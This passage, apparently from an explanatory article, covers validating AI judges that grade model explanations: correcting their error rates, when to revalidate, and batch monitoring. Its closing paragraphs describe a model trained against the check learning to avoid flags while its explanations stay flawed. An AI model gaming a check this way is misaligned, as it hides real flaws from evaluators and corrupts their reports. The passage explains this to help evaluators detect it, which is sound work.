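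These calculations assume that the reviewed explanations are independent. Ten explanations of the same bug by the same model may all repeat one mistake, in which case reviewing all ten provides little more information than reviewing one. Sampling different cases is better than sampling several explanations of each case.

Readers need to know how the evaluator calculated a corrected figure. In a checklist, Fiedler asks evaluators to state the correction method, the number of human labels, whether the labels came from the same model, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. If the judge turns out to be poor, Fiedler recommends drawing a more cautious conclusion rather than searching for the method that gives the most favourable result.

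### When to repeat the validation

A check's error rates are specific to the combination of judge, prompt, task and model under test. Fiedler shows that applying one model's error rates to another can reverse a comparison. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a Youden's J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. A Rogan–Gladen correction with one shared set of error rates wrongly put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The tuned prediction-powered method, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 15 points.

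A shared correction can distort the comparison between two models even when the judge's error rates on them are similar. On mathematics questions, the judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind.

A new task also requires new validation, even within one subject. When Calderon and colleagues tested models on images of skin lesions, all of them passed the test on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. Changing the prompt can also change the result. In the tests by Omar and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 53% of the datasets when it combined the answers from three prompts, but on 29% with step-by-step reasoning alone. A judge that has passed a test on explanations of loan refusals therefore needs another before it is used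 on explanations of code, and another if its prompt changes.

Replacing the judge takes the least work, because the evaluator can run the new judge on explanations that experts have already graded. This works only if nobody tuned the new judge on those grades and none of them were in its training data. Farzi and colleagues delay the release of their human judgments for this reason, and recommend collecting new judgments on new topics as models change.

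For routine monitoring, an evaluator can have experts grade a few randomly chosen passes from every batch, although small samples reveal only large changes. If the first 100 passes included 27 flawed explanations, a second 100 would have to include about 40 for the difference to clearly exceed chance. Pooling several batches helps detect slower changes, as long as nothing else about the system has changed.

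Training a model to pass the check is the most dangerous change, because the model can learn to avoid flags while its explanations stay flawed. Suppose developers reward a model whenever its explanation passes the invented verdict match. The model learns to state the same verdict in its explanation as in its prediction, but its reasons don't improve. The 50 flags disappear, while 300 of 1,000 explanations are still flawed. Recall falls from 13% to zero, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates gives a flaw rate of −12%, which an evaluator would probably report as no flaws.

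Real training may also improve the reasons, but the check that supplied the reward can't show whether it did. Lu and colleagues trained a model, DagVul, with rewards for complete chains of reasoning and correct conclusions. Their reviewers had graded 400 explanations from ten other models, so the judge's error rates may not apply to DagVul's explanations. The evaluator needs experts to grade a fresh sample of the trained model's explanations, including ones that passed the automatic check, and has to keep those grades out of the next round of training.
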